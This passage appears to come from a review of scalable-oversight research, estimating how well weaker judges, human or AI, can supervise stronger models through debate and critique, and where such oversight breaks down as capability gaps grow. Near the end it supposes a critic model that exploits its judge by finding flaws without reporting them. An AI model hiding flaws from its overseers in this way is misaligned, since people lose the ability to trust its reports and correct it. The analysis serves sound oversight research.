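But when Engels and colleagues extended their lines to a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate for debate was only 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Solving the formula for the ratings shows how small an advantage this is:

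400 × log₁₀(0.517/0.483) ≈ 12 points

A judge who was right 75% of the time would need a lead of about 191 points.

The 51.7% figure also accounts for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each worked 72% of the time would succeed together about 52% of the time. Even with the best number of stages, estimated success generally fell as the capability gap grew.

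These estimates are very uncertain. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap lies outside the data. Each set had only 20 questions, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, well behind the best models of late 2026. The researchers also assumed that the straight lines continue.

That assumption matters most for human judges, who will not improve as models do. Suppose a person now has a 100-point lead over the debaters and so is right 64% of the time. The debaters then gain 400 points of general ability.

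| Rise in debaters' rating per point of general ability | Person's new lead | Chance of picking the right side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −100 | 36% |

If the debaters' line is truly flat, the person does as well as before, however capable the debaters become. But even a modest slope would make the debate useless or misleading, and 20 questions per set may be too few to rule out such a slope.

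### Whether AI judges behave like people

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates about scientific developments to people and to AI judges. People's accuracy rose by about ten points across the three groups who judged the claim they had read about. The AI judges' results varied widely.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
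| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The paper's title is too strong in claiming that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate. GPT-5.2 made 37% fewer errors after the debates, whereas people made about 20% fewer. Most of the models also had little room to improve. The choice of judge can reverse the conclusion, so a result from one AI judge is weak evidence about another, let alone about people.

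To imitate people who start out wrong, the researchers told some models to hold a false general belief. People with such beliefs became about 16 points more accurate. Among the models, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models may only have been role-playing, since their instructions were to answer from the assigned viewpoint but revise it if given good reasons.

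AI judges also gained less from voting than people did. Majority votes among three people raised accuracy substantially, but votes among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate than the copies' votes before the debate. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and giving these copies the same instructions made this more likely.

On factual questions like these, AI judges therefore make debate look less useful than it is for people who start out ignorant or mistaken, and make the final verdicts look more accurate than people's would be. For code, AI judges probably make debate look more useful than it would be for people. The AI judges that benefited from Elasky and colleagues' debates nearly always worked through the program or puzzle themselves, which people may not have the time or patience to do. Critiques did not help OpenAI's contractors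 choose between solutions to hard contest problems in 20 minutes, although the critic was also weak.

### What to expect for assisted people

If people respond as the AI judges did, assistance will help them most when the capability gap is moderate, because they need little help when the gap is small and can't use it when the gap is very large. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest the same pattern for debate, but nobody has tested it by varying the gap for human judges.

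People would also lose the advantage of knowing things the model doesn't, which Recchia and colleagues expect to shrink as models improve. The earlier formula for a person working with a critic shows that this loss need not be disastrous.

| | Errors the critic finds (R) | Share of those the person keeps (k) | Share of the critic's misses the person finds (m) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
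| Now (invented values) | 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Person finds nothing alone | 80% | 95% | 0% | 76% |
| Person also can't confirm half of the critic's findings | 80% | 50% | 0% | 40% |

Losing the ability to find errors lowers the score by four points here, and losing the ability to confirm them lowers it by another 36. Predicting that assisted people will keep up therefore assumes that serious flaws remain easy to check once explained. That is plausible for a program that fails on a particular input, but much less plausible for a flaw in a long argument, given how often the judge in Kenton and colleagues' logic debates went wrong after hearing the right objection.

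The prediction also assumes that R stays high, so the critic has to improve along with the model it criticises. Elasky and colleagues' critics were copies of the proposer and caught between 47% and 78% of its wrong solutions. They had no incentive to hide flaws, but a critic that had learned to exploit its judge might find flaws without reporting them.

Researchers could test the human part of this prediction now, because Elasky and colleagues have released their debate transcripts. Programmers could judge the same solutions with and without the critic's comments, which would show whether people catch as many errors as the AI judges that replaced them.
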